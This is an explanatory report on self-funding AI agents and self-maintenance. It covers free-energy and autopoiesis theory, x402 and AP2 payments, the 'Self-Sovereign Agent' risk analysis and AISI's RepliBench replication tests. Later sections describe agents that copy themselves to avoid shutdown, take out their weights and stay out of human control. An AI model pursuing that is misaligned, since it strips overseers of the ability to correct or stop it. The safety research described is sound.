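# Self-funding AI agents and whether paying their own way would make them self-maintaining

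## What it means for a system to maintain itself

A self-funding AI agent uses its own income to pay for the computing, model calls and services it uses. Typically, a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, chooses the actions, and a scaffold (the code, prompts, memory files and tools around the model) carries them out. The agent also has a wallet, software that holds the cryptographic keys controlling an account of digital money. With a wallet, it can take payment for work, rent a server and buy inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output. Providers usually charge for inference by the amount of text processed. Some agents can also start copies of themselves. Developers have built a number of self-funding agents and proposed others.

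Self-funding agents bear on an old problem about how organisms differ from machines. An organism feeds, repairs damage and avoids danger, and it falls apart when it stops doing so. A computer program ordinarily does none of this, because people keep it running. An agent that paid its own way looks like a case in between. Whether it is one depends on what self-maintenance requires. A system maintains itself when its own activity produces or secures the conditions of its continued existence. The free energy principle, a piece of mathematics from neuroscience, offers one account of this, and work in theoretical biology on systems that produce themselves offers another.

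### Surprise and free energy

The free energy principle is the claim that any system which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a bound on how surprising its observations are. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain, and he and others have since extended it to cells, evolution and physical things in general. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, call it influential and controversial. Part of the controversy is that no experiment could refute it. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, compares it to calculus in this respect and holds that only the specific models researchers build with it can fail a test.

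The account starts from a boundary, such as the membrane through which the inside and outside of a cell affect each other. Friston and his colleagues define such a boundary statistically and call it a Markov blanket. Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry influence outwards. The causes of a system's sensations therefore affect it only indirectly, through the blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spider, which has access to the fly only through vibrations in the web.

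An observation, *o*, might be a signal from the nerves that register body temperature, and the hidden state of the world or body that caused it, *s*, might be an infection. A generative model is a joint probability, *p*(*o*, *s*), over the two. It combines how likely each hidden state is to begin with and how likely each observation is given that state. Adding up over all the hidden states gives *p*(*o*), the probability of the observation under the model. The surprise of the observation is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, −ln *p*(*o*), so less likely observations have higher surprise. Surprise in this technical sense measures how atypical a sensory exchange is, as *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) explains, and doesn't require anyone to feel anything.

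Surprise is always relative to a kind of creature, and body temperature is the standard example. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) point out in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* that a body temperature of 37 °C has low surprise for a human being, while 10 °C has very high surprise. The distribution of temperatures is different for a lizard. The states in which a creature has low surprise are, roughly, the states in which that kind of creature stays alive.

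An organism cannot work out its surprise directly, because that would require the true distribution of states in which it is viable, and it has no access to that. What it can work with is a substitute, variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise:

*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − ln *p*(*o*) ≥ −ln *p*(*o*)

Here *F* is the variational free energy, and *q*(*s*) is the system's current approximate belief about the hidden states, a probability distribution that its internal states encode. The exact answer, *p*(*s* | *o*), is the probability of each hidden state given the observation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *q*(*s*) is from *p*(*s* | *o*). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so *F* is an upper bound on the surprise. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) derives an equivalent formula that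 avoids computing both the surprise and the exact answer, which seems just as hard to obtain: sum *q*(*s*) ln [*q*(*s*) / *p*(*o*, *s*)] over the hidden states. This formula uses only the current belief, *q*(*s*), and the generative model, *p*(*o*, *s*), both of which the system embodies.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two terms, surprise and divergence. Suppose the temperature signal has two values, normal and feverish, and the only hidden cause is infection. In the model, infection has a starting probability of 2 per cent. A feverish signal has a probability of 50 per cent with an infection and 0.1 per cent without one, so its overall probability is about 1.1 per cent and its surprise is 4.51. If the system's belief puts infection at 50 per cent when the signal arrives, the divergence is 0.56 and free energy is 5.07. Moving the belief to the exact answer, 91 per cent,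 removes the divergence and lowers free energy to 4.51, the minimum that changing the belief can achieve. But if the body then clears the infection and the signal returns to normal, surprise drops to 0.01.

The two steps correspond to perception and action, and the difference between them is the part of the theory that matters for self-maintenance. Perception changes the belief and so lowers only the divergence, while surprise can be lowered only by action, which changes what there is to observe. Bruineberg and colleagues imagine someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C whose internal dynamics adjusted until 39.8 °C was the expected value. That person would not live long and should go to the doctor instead. They also consider a body that regulates itself to 38 °C when its enzymes need 37 °C. Its predictions may come true, but it is still in trouble because its model does not fit the body it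 is supposed to keep alive. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the related general point that minimising free energy minimises a bound on surprise, but not necessarily surprise itself.

### Self-evidencing

Statisticians call *p*(*o*) the evidence for a model, because data give some support to a model that made them probable. Low surprise is therefore the same thing as high model evidence. If we also treat an organism as a model of its world, because its build and habits reflect the regularities of its environment, then an organism that keeps its surprise low is gathering evidence for itself. This is called self-evidencing, which means acting and perceiving so as to keep gathering evidence for a model under which one exists.

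The philosopher Jakob Hohwy took the term "self-evidencing" from Carl Hempel's work on scientific explanation. In *The self-evidencing brain*, he explains it with a footprint in the snow. You look out of the window, see the print and conclude that a burglar has been about. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your evidence for the burglar. This circle is harmless as long as nobody disputes the evidence. If someone suggests that hoaxers made the print, you cannot answer by citing the burglar, and you need independent evidence. Hohwy claims that a brain which minimises the error in its predictions is in the same kind of circle. By explaining its sensory input it gains evidence for its own model, and it can also look for more, as you might walk to the window expecting to find a footprint.

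The burglar's existence doesn't depend on whether you look out of the window. In the organism's case, Hohwy argues, the model or agent would not exist unless the sensory input it explains away occurred, which makes the idea relevant to survival. Warm blood is evidence that a warm-blooded animal is present, and if the blood goes cold and stays cold, the animal soon dies.

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, derives self-evidencing from physics. Some processes keep returning close to certain states, as a heartbeat does, or a person's weekday mornings. On average, such a system moves towards the states it is more likely to occupy, which mathematically amounts to minimising surprise. Friston contrasts a drop of oil in a cup of water, which is still there to measure every three minutes, with a drop of ink, which disperses. In this sense, he concludes, "all systems that exist" are self-evidencing.

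### A permissive and a demanding reading

If that last statement is the definition, an oil drop qualifies, and so do the rocks, trees and societies that Ramstead lists among the "things" to which the principle applies. On this permissive reading, whatever persists as the kind of thing it is counts as self-evidencing. Its defenders do not suppose that rocks think. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) describe the inference as a "useful explanatory fiction". The object behaves as if it were inferring something about its surroundings, and the mathematics of inference is a convenient way to describe what it does. They also explain a thing's stability by its persistence, not the other way round.

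On that reading, the principle cannot show whether a thing keeps *itself* going, because it takes persistence as given and redescribes it. It applies to a chatbot in a data centre and equally to the air conditioning. Hohwy's later book, *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), is similarly broad. He treats self-evidencing as an a priori way to describe any self-organising thing that exists, so it would make no sense to say that some organisms had evolved it and others had not. He adds that self-evidencing agents perceive, decide and act on their own, but by this he means without labelled training data or other outside supervision. An agent could have that informational independence while someone else paid for its electricity.

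Kirchhoff and colleagues, including Friston, recognised that a definition this broad might be empty as an account of autonomy, so they drew a distinction within active inference, their term for perceiving and acting so as to minimise free energy. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one movable beam, an arrangement the physicist Christiaan Huygens studied in the seventeenth century, illustrate what they call *mere* active inference. Each clock's swing nudges the beam, which nudges the other clock, and in time the two synchronise. You could then infer the state of one from the state of the other, so each can be treated as a model of its neighbour, with the beam as the Markov blanket. But the pendulums cannot change how they relate to the beam. Their present state and the forces on them fully determine their motion.

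*Adaptive* active inference requires more. The system must have a generative model that reaches into the future, covering what would follow from different things it might do, and it must select among those actions by the surprise it expects from each. The authors' example is an animal that cannot swim, near the bank of a river. On one side of the bank it keeps its bodily integrity, and on the other it does not. It cannot find out which side is which by trying both. To stay alive it has to act on expectations about what would happen, and the prior belief that creatures like it are not found in water keeps it at a safe distance. Friston drew much the same line, in the same year, between a virus and a vegan. Both minimise surprise, but only the vegan has a model with enough temporal depth to plan around being cold, hungry or dead. (He was after a mark of consciousness, which is a further matter.)

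On a demanding reading, then, only systems that act to secure their own conditions of existence count as self-evidencing. The riverbank animal meets two requirements, since it looks ahead and has something to lose. A chess program meets only the first, because it looks many moves ahead but nothing it foresees affects whether it keeps running. The formal apparatus of adaptive active inference mostly describes looking ahead. To explain what it is for a system to have something to lose, Kirchhoff and colleagues turn to an older tradition in biology.

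### Self-production and the risk of falling apart

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis, literally self-production, for the organisation of a system whose processes continually produce its own parts and boundary. Their main example is the living cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of metabolism close enough together to react. In a passage that Kirchhoff and colleagues quote, Varela and his co-authors write that if the process stops, the components gradually diffuse back into a molecular soup. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but does not produce itself.

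Bich and Arnellos argue that autopoiesis entails intrinsic instability as well as self-production. A cell's parts do not last, so the cell has to keep making them. They reject the interpretation of autopoiesis as a kind of stability, like that of a thermostat, and trace that sort of interpretation to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby.

This instability is called precariousness, the condition of a system whose parts and processes would decay or stop if its own activity did not renew them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has done much to make it central to the theory. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) study it in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that re-forms every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. It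 persists only because each arrangement produces the next, and a stray "on" square in its path can destroy it. Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three types of fragility (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) according to which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which are emergent, and so liable to disintegrate without ongoing maintenance. The grid and update rule of the Game of Life cannot wear out, so the glider faces no risk from their decay, whereas nearly everything a cell is made of can break down.

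A precarious system that can only repeat itself will last just as long as conditions suit it. In 2005 Di Paolo therefore proposed adaptivity as a further requirement. The system must, in some circumstances, detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and change course before it reaches them. A bacterium that swims towards richer sugar before its reserves run out is adaptive. One that carried on as usual until it starved would have been autopoietic until it died, but not adaptive.

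In 2015, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio combined these ideas in a theory of biological autonomy. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes two sides to an autonomous system in their theory. Internally, it is a network of interdependent components that together produce and maintain one another. Externally, it interacts with its environment in ways that maintain that internal organisation, which is what Moreno and Mossio mean by agency. For example, a rabbit's muscles, gut and senses allow it to forage, and foraging feeds those same parts.

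In this theory, an autonomous organism must govern its own exchange of matter and energy with its environment, and that exchange must sustain the organism. The organism need not be self-sufficient. A rabbit does not make the grass it eats, and no organism could survive without outside matter and energy.

### The objection that others keep the system running

An ordinary AI system meets hardly any of these conditions. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are stored on disks in a data centre. A utility supplies the power, technicians replace the chips that fail, and an operator pays for both and decides when to switch the system off. Nothing the model writes renews the disks, and the system keeps running only while people think it is worth the expense. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, almost everything that could fail is hardwired relative to the system, and the maintenance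 happens outside it.

Fulda similarly distinguishes the purposes of machines from those of organisms. A guided missile or a thermostat pursues a goal and corrects for disturbances, but the goal is derivative because designers set it from outside. An organism's goals are intrinsic to it. A thermostat holds a temperature steady, as a warm-blooded body does, but it lasts just as well in a cold room, so the temperature matters only to the people in the house.

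The objection is strongest when it claims only that an ordinary AI system's own activity does not obtain and direct the support on which that activity depends. Relying on others cannot be what disqualifies the machine, since rabbits depend on grass and infants depend on their parents. An AI system can also bring in resources. A commercial chatbot brings in subscriptions, and part of that money pays for the servers it runs on. But the company collects the money and decides where it goes, and the chatbot would answer in the same way if all of it went to shareholders, so if anything in that arrangement maintains itself, it is the company.

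An obvious reply to this objection, and the proposal this report examines, is to build an agent that has to earn its running costs. The agent needs a server and inference to act at all. If sellers provide these only for payment, the agent has no money except what it earns, and it does the buying itself, then its activity depends on its income and its income depends on its activity, much as with the rabbit. Its expected revenue must at least equal its total running cost over a chosen period, which is the break-even condition. Like body temperature, its wallet balance has to stay within bounds, and the lower bound is zero. An agent that detected a falling balance and looked for better-paid work before the money ran out would also seem to be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense.

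People disagree about whether paying for its own upkeep would make an agent self-maintaining. A cell makes its own membrane, while the agent would only rent machines that others build and repair. But animals also eat food that other organisms made.

### Four questions to put to each case

Actual and proposed agents differ considerably in how closely they fit this description, and they can fall short of it in several separate ways. Four questions identify where an agent falls short.

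1. **Does the agent's own activity bring in what keeps it running?** This is largely a matter of following the money. Someone pays for the server and for the inference, and it may be the agent out of its earnings, or a developer, or well-wishers who like the experiment. An initial gift need not count against the agent, since animals also start life on reserves from their parents. A subsidy that never ends is another matter, and so is an agent that covers one bill while its operator quietly covers the larger ones.

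2. **What exactly is kept going?** There are at least four candidates: the running process, the memory it has accumulated, the weights of the model, and the lineage, that is, a chain of copies descended from one first instance. In an animal the body, its memories and the activity of its brain normally end together. In software they separate easily. An agent that rents its model from a provider does nothing to preserve the weights, which would be there without it, and a lineage can continue while every single member of it shuts down. Replacement of parts is no obstacle in itself. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, treat identity as a constant process of self-reconfiguration, which implies a model of oneself and the energy to rebuild it. But an agent should get credit only for the item that its own income in fact secures.

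3. **Would failure end it irreversibly?** When a cell's metabolism stops for long enough, its parts disperse and no later supply of sugar will bring it back. A program whose server shuts down over an unpaid bill may be in a quite different position. If its files survive on a disk, or in a backup on the developer's laptop, anyone who pays the bill can start it again where it left off. Such an agent has been suspended, and it is precarious only to the extent that something would really be lost, for instance because the host deletes the disk and no copy exists.

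4. **Does its continued existence guide what it does, or is it only a means to an assigned task?** Fulda's account of purpose suggests how to find out. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle turns left and right if it turns right; we learn what the goal is by changing the circumstances and seeing what stays constant. With an agent, one could raise the price of its server and see whether it changes its line of work. That would show that it tracks its solvency, though an agent might do so merely to finish a job. A more telling change is to make shutting down the best way to complete the task. An agent for which survival is only a means should then let itself stop. Even this test has a gap, because a developer can write "stay solvent" into the instructions. Survival is then the assigned task, and the agent's behaviour alone will not settle whose goal it is.

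## Proposals for agents that hold and spend money

To pay for its own server and inference, an agent has to be able to receive and spend money, but the usual ways of doing so are designed for people and businesses. Xu points out in *The Agent Economy* (2026) that banks require a passport or similar document to open an account, and card networks require a registered business. A program has neither. A person or company can open the account instead, but then they own the money and the agent spends it with their permission.

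Fees are the other obstacle. Card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, so an agent that wanted to buy a single answer from a model for a tenth of a cent would pay a fee about 300 times the price.

Most proposals use digital money on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. To hold money there, an agent needs only a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It signs payments with the private key, which has to stay secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. A program can generate the pair in a moment without identifying itself.

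Xu extends this to a plan for a whole economy of agents. Owners of computing hardware would advertise it on a blockchain, and agents would bid for it with money they had earned from their own services. Xu expects closed loops in which agents "maintain themselves without human financial intermediation", but does not report a working example. Xu also thinks that machines have no drive of their own to survive and that someone outside has to set their goals. Under this plan, an agent would therefore be able to keep itself running, but whether it did so would depend on its instructions.

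### One x402 payment

The most widely used payment scheme of this kind is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. It is named after the status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol browsers and servers use to communicate. Engineers reserved the code in the 1990s but then hardly used it.

Suppose an agent wants a model to summarise a document, and a seller charges one cent for this. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* and Cloudflare's *x402* describe essentially the same sequence:

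1. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request for the summary.
2. The server replies with code 402 and the terms: the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's address.
3. The agent's wallet prepares a payment on those terms and signs it with the private key. The token is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin, which means a digital token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one US dollar.
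4. The agent sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment, usually through a facilitator, a third party that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. If the payment is invalid, the server replies with another 402.
6. The server produces the summary.
7. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the cent moves from the agent's address to the seller's. This step is the settlement.
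8. The server sends the summary, with a confirmation of the payment.

The facilitator never holds the money, but it usually pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas, so a one-cent purchase costs the buyer one cent. The buyer needs only a wallet with money in it, not an account or password.

No step in this sequence requires a person, so an agent could buy inference whenever it ran short. It could also earn money the same way, as the seller. Automaton, an agent that stops when it cannot pay, uses x402. But the protocol does not require an agent at either end. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, notes that anyone can write a script that carries out the same steps and leaves an identical record on the blockchain.

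### Who holds the keys

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how accounts on the Ethereum blockchain have developed. The original type of account has a single private key. Whoever has the key can spend the money, but must sign every transaction. A newer type is a small program on the blockchain that can enforce rules, such as a spending limit or an expiry date for a key that the owner has lent out.

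At one extreme, only the agent holds the key. This is hard to arrange because the people who run a rented server may be able to copy a key stored in a file there, and a developer who set up the wallet may have kept a copy too. Xu proposes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps secrets such as keys from the machine's owner and can prove which code it is running. Many existing agents are much less independent. A wallet company commonly keeps the keys for its customers' agents and tops up all of their wallets from one central account.

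At the other extreme, a person authorises the spending. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2 is meant to let a merchant verify that a person authorised an agent's purchase. It does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of the authorisation. One mandate covers the goods and another covers the payment.

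The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two modes. If the person is present, the agent assembles the purchase, and the person checks the exact goods and price and signs. If not, the person signs limits in advance, such as a budget and the cards the agent may use. These limits include the agent's public key. When the agent finds something within the limits, it signs the purchase with its own key and presents both signatures. The merchant checks the goods against the limits, and the payment provider checks the payment. No language model may run the consent screen, and the specification recommends that the limits expire as soon as the task allows. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

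AP2 and x402 can be used together. x402 moves the money, and AP2 establishes that someone with the authority to spend it agreed. AP2's developers publish a sample in which an agent pays through x402 within limits a person has signed.

Suppose a person signs a mandate that lets an agent spend $500 on its own server and inference. The agent chooses the host, pays the bills and keeps running, so its own activity helps maintain it. But once it has spent the $500 or the mandate has expired, it continues only if the person signs again. The person might do so because the agent is useful, but they still own the money and decide each time whether to continue the arrangement, just as a company decides whether to keep running a chatbot that brings in subscriptions.

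An agent that holds the only key to its wallet can make payments without anyone's consent, but it doesn't necessarily keep itself going, because someone else may supply the money. A developer could, for example, send a monthly allowance to a wallet that only the agent can open. An agent could also earn enough to cover all its costs while its owner holds a spare key and could take the earnings. Whether an agent pays its own way therefore depends on its income rather than on who holds the keys.

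Even if an agent alone holds the key, Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block the agent's address from moving its USDC. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6 per cent of the value moved by x402 payments.

### The self-sovereign agent

While the proposals so far concern payment, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe a complete agent that would cover its running costs from its earnings. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and manages the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts online without ongoing human involvement. They say they are analysing a risk and do not advocate building such an agent. They think no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but that one could in the near term.

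The definition has four parts:

- **Operational independence:** the agent performs tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires, manages and spends enough to keep operating "without a fixed human sponsor".
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party could easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

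Resource autonomy is close to self-maintenance as theorists of biological autonomy understand it, and adaptive capability resembles the adaptivity that Di Paolo added to autopoiesis. Persistence has no counterpart in that theory. A rabbit maintains itself even though a fox can easily kill it, so an agent could in principle maintain itself even if it had an off switch.

Qu and colleagues arrange the route to full self-sovereignty in four levels, each of which adds something to the one before.

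| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools, using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its access |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs from income | The host shuts down its server, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys, memory and policies | Other people remove copies faster than new ones appear |
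| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code, and test the revisions | Conditions change faster than it can adapt |

The idea that an agent might maintain itself by paying its own costs becomes relevant at level 2. From level 3 on, Qu and colleagues treat each machine as disposable, and the agent maintains a lineage of copies instead. The copies inherit keys and memory, but an agent that rents its model could reach level 4 without doing anything to preserve the model's weights.

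Qu and colleagues also consider three arrangements for the money that an agent's copies earn. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. All the copies could share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop the entire lineage by emptying it. Or each copy could keep a private wallet and pass on part of any surplus to the developer, as a kind of tax. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the copies might cover all their costs and still depend on the developer not to empty it.

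The developer also sets these agents' goals. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue developer-set objectives without rewriting them, and they give long-term survival and sustained revenue as examples. If a developer assigns an agent the objective of survival, its efforts to stay solvent would not show that the goal was its own.

### Breaking even

To count as self-funding at level 2, an agent must meet the break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as a sum of five costs:

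*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

*E*[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and each *C* is a cost over the same period. Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are the outside software and data services the agent uses, and cloud covers server rental and storage. Transactions are the fees for moving digital money. Retries are the inference and services used in failed attempts, which the agent has to pay for even though they produce nothing it can sell.

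The sum excludes human labour, which is correct for an agent that needs none. But an operator who spends an hour a week fixing crashes or renewing accounts is subsidising the agent, and the sum would not include that subsidy. It also excludes the cost of developing the agent. That seems fair, since animals do not have to return the resources their parents used to produce them.

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that running costs will exceed what agents can earn. They accept it for the near term but think it will weaken as models become cheaper and more efficient. They add that an agent could work in one narrow trade, or only when that trade is profitable. An agent that relied on intermittent profits would need savings to cover the gaps, or someone to restart it when business picked up, and that person would be helping to maintain it.

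### Replacing copies that are removed

At level 3, Qu and colleagues add a condition for the lineage:

*λ*(spawn) > *λ*(takedown)

Here *λ*(spawn) is the rate at which new, working instances appear, and *λ*(takedown) is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities remove them. The lineage can continue as long as new instances appear faster than existing ones are removed.

The condition makes persistence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each instance independently starts copies at one constant rate and faces removal at another, as in a birth–death process. When the condition holds, a lineage that begins with one instance dies out with probability *λ*(takedown)/*λ*(spawn). If instances on average start two copies a year and face removal once a year, the lineage has an even chance of dying out, mostly because its first few members may be removed before they copy themselves.

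Each copy of an agent must also cover its own server rental and inference costs to break even. Ten copies therefore need ten times the income of one, but copying an agent does not create new customers. If the copies compete for the same work, each one earns less, and some will run out of money and stop running even if no host shuts them down.

### Whether agents can do work that people pay for

For evidence on income, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, but in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

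Suppose an agent costs $15 a day to run and earns $40 for each job that meets the standard (both prices are invented). To cover its costs, it needs an average of 0.375 successful jobs a day. That takes 15 attempts a day at a success rate of 2.5 per cent, and about 0.9 at 41.3 per cent.

This assumes that there are always customers and that attempts cost nothing beyond the $15. The second assumption matters a good deal at the old success rate, when an attempt brought in $1 on average (2.5 per cent of $40). If each attempt used more than a dollar's worth of extra inference, the agent would lose money on average, and more attempts would increase the loss. At the new rate an attempt brings in $16.52 on average. Qu and colleagues mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run. An hour of its work per attempt would have used up all the expected income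 at the old rate, and would use about 6 per cent of it at the new one if MiniMax M2.5 could match the success rate of the best model.

An agent can also meet the break-even condition and still run out of money, because the condition describes an average and a run of failures can use up the agent's savings. Suppose it makes one attempt a day at the new rate and starts with $60, enough for four days. Its expected income exceeds its costs by $1.52 a day, but it has a 12 per cent chance of failing on all four days, which would leave it no money for the fifth. For this reason, Qu and colleagues include a reserve in their description of the agent's finances.

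Qu and colleagues draw different conclusions about agents' earnings in two versions of their paper. In the version dated 13 April 2026, they cite the 2.5 per cent success rate and conclude that agents struggle to generate economic value consistently. In a version dated 16 March, they cite the same index together with another benchmark and conclude that agents can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. A success rate cannot support either conclusion without data on prices and costs, and the April version does include a call for benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together.

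The index also leaves out the work of finding customers, because the researchers supply the projects. In the March version, Qu and colleagues list some of the obstacles: online platforms check identities, set puzzles to keep out software and may ban accounts that turn out to be automated. For real income, they cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by its developer. That would cover the $15 a day in the example almost twice over, but the figure is revenue, not profit, and comes from one person's account of one week.

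The improvement from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent greatly weakens the objection that agents cannot do the work, but it has no bearing on whether anyone will hire them.

### How much people are buying

AgentMarketIndex, which tracks paid services for agents, estimated demand at about $87,000 over 30 days in December 2026, spread across about 97,660 services, or an average of 89 cents per service. The index multiplies the number of calls to each service by its list price, so the total is an estimate of what the calls would have cost, not a record of what sellers received. Sellers who called their own services would also raise the figure.

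Payments on a blockchain leave a public record, which allows a sounder measurement. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, over 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, then tried to work out how many were real purchases.

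The usual signs of fake trading are no help here. Investigators of other markets look for payments that are automatic, frequent and identical in size, but a genuine agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent per call produces just that pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They traced who had funded each wallet and where the sellers' takings went, grouped the wallets that belonged together and sorted the payments into three classes:

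- **Fictitious, 21.2 per cent of payments:** a wallet paid itself, or the money circulated within a group and none of it ever left. Three wallets made 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of one another in November 2025.
- **Internal, 63.8 per cent:** payer and seller belonged to the same group, although some money did leave it. Ling and colleagues do not claim that these payments are fraudulent, since a company might be doing its internal bookkeeping this way for real customers.
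- **Unattributed, 15.0 per cent:** the money went to someone outside any group they could identify.

Inflating the number of payments is cheap because the facilitators cover the gas. The gas for all 136.7 million cost them about $356,000.

Ling and colleagues put genuine, independent demand somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The upper figure is everything they could not prove to be fictitious, including all the internal payments. At $15 a day, as in the earlier example, the lower figure would have supported about 45 agents over the period and the upper one about 4,800, if agents had received all the money.

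The catalogue gives a clearer idea of what an individual seller could expect. Its 25,163 listings on Base directed payments to only 811 distinct recipients, and 624 of them had ever received one. The median total received among those 624 was $3.96, and only 97 had reached $100, which is less than a week's costs at $15 a day. Many of these sellers were probably testing the system or had given up, so not all were seriously trying to make a living, but the figures do suggest that an agent would find few customers by listing a service and waiting.

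Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much x402 spending comes from agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million. A permissive test for agents required small payments of varying size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either joined a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller. Roughly $1.9 million (7.5 per cent) passed the permissive test and $150,000 (0.6 per cent) passed the strict one. Hodge estimates that agents spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026.

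These tests could easily miss a self-funding agent. An agent that always bought the same model from the same provider at a fixed price would look like a script, a problem Hodge acknowledges for single-purpose agents in general. An agent that earned its income from five regular clients would be excluded along with other sellers that had too few buyers. A self-funding agent's customers also don't have to be agents, so the share of agents among buyers is a better guide to how many agents buy their supplies this way than to how much they could earn. x402 records also leave out income from freelance sites, trading and token sales, and they don't establish how much any deployed agent has earned. Trials such as OpenLife, in which six agents had to earn their running costs, provide more direct evidence of earnings.

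The payment records are relevant to judging whether an agent's own activity brings in what keeps it running. In one of the internal groups that Ling and colleagues traced, a funder distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient. The recipient returned 98 per cent of the money to the funder. Over the period, the wallets received $1.26 million in x402 payments, of which $314 came from outside the group. Nearly all of the money had been the operator's to begin with, though a wallet's receipts might have made it appear to support itself. Income therefore counts towards an agent's self-maintenance only if it comes from someone other than the people who run the agent.

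## RepliBench: testing whether models can fund and copy themselves

Payment records show roughly how much people buy from agents, but not whether a model has the skills to find money, rent a computer and start a copy of itself there. Safety researchers study these skills as "autonomous replication", in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on other machines without human help. They worry mainly that such an agent would be hard to shut down.

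METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave language-model agents a dozen tasks of this kind in 2023, and the agents completed only the easiest. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *RepliBench*, a broader set of tests that covers every stage from getting money to keeping a copy running.

### Four parts of replication

AISI started from the outcome, an agent that has spread across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities it would need. This is an adaptation of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a failure could come about. It led to four capabilities:

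| Capability | What AISI asks of the model | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Can it get the money or computing that new copies need? | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Obtaining weights | Can it get its own weights out of a controlled environment? | Move a set of weights to another server despite security measures |
| Replicating onto computers | Can it set itself up on new machines? | Deploy a copy that can deploy a further copy |
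| Persistence | Can it keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control? | Build a system for coordinating a network of machines |

The tasks fall into 20 families, most of which have easier and harder variants. AISI's announcement gives the total number of tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. For safety, the models worked in a sealed test environment. AISI simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud companies, where possible.

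One of the replication tasks also tests whether the copy can copy itself, as the original did. This matters because a copy that can't do so would end its lineage.

### The April 2025 results

AISI tested seven models and published scores for the best five. None could do everything on the list. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them when only the hardest variants counted.

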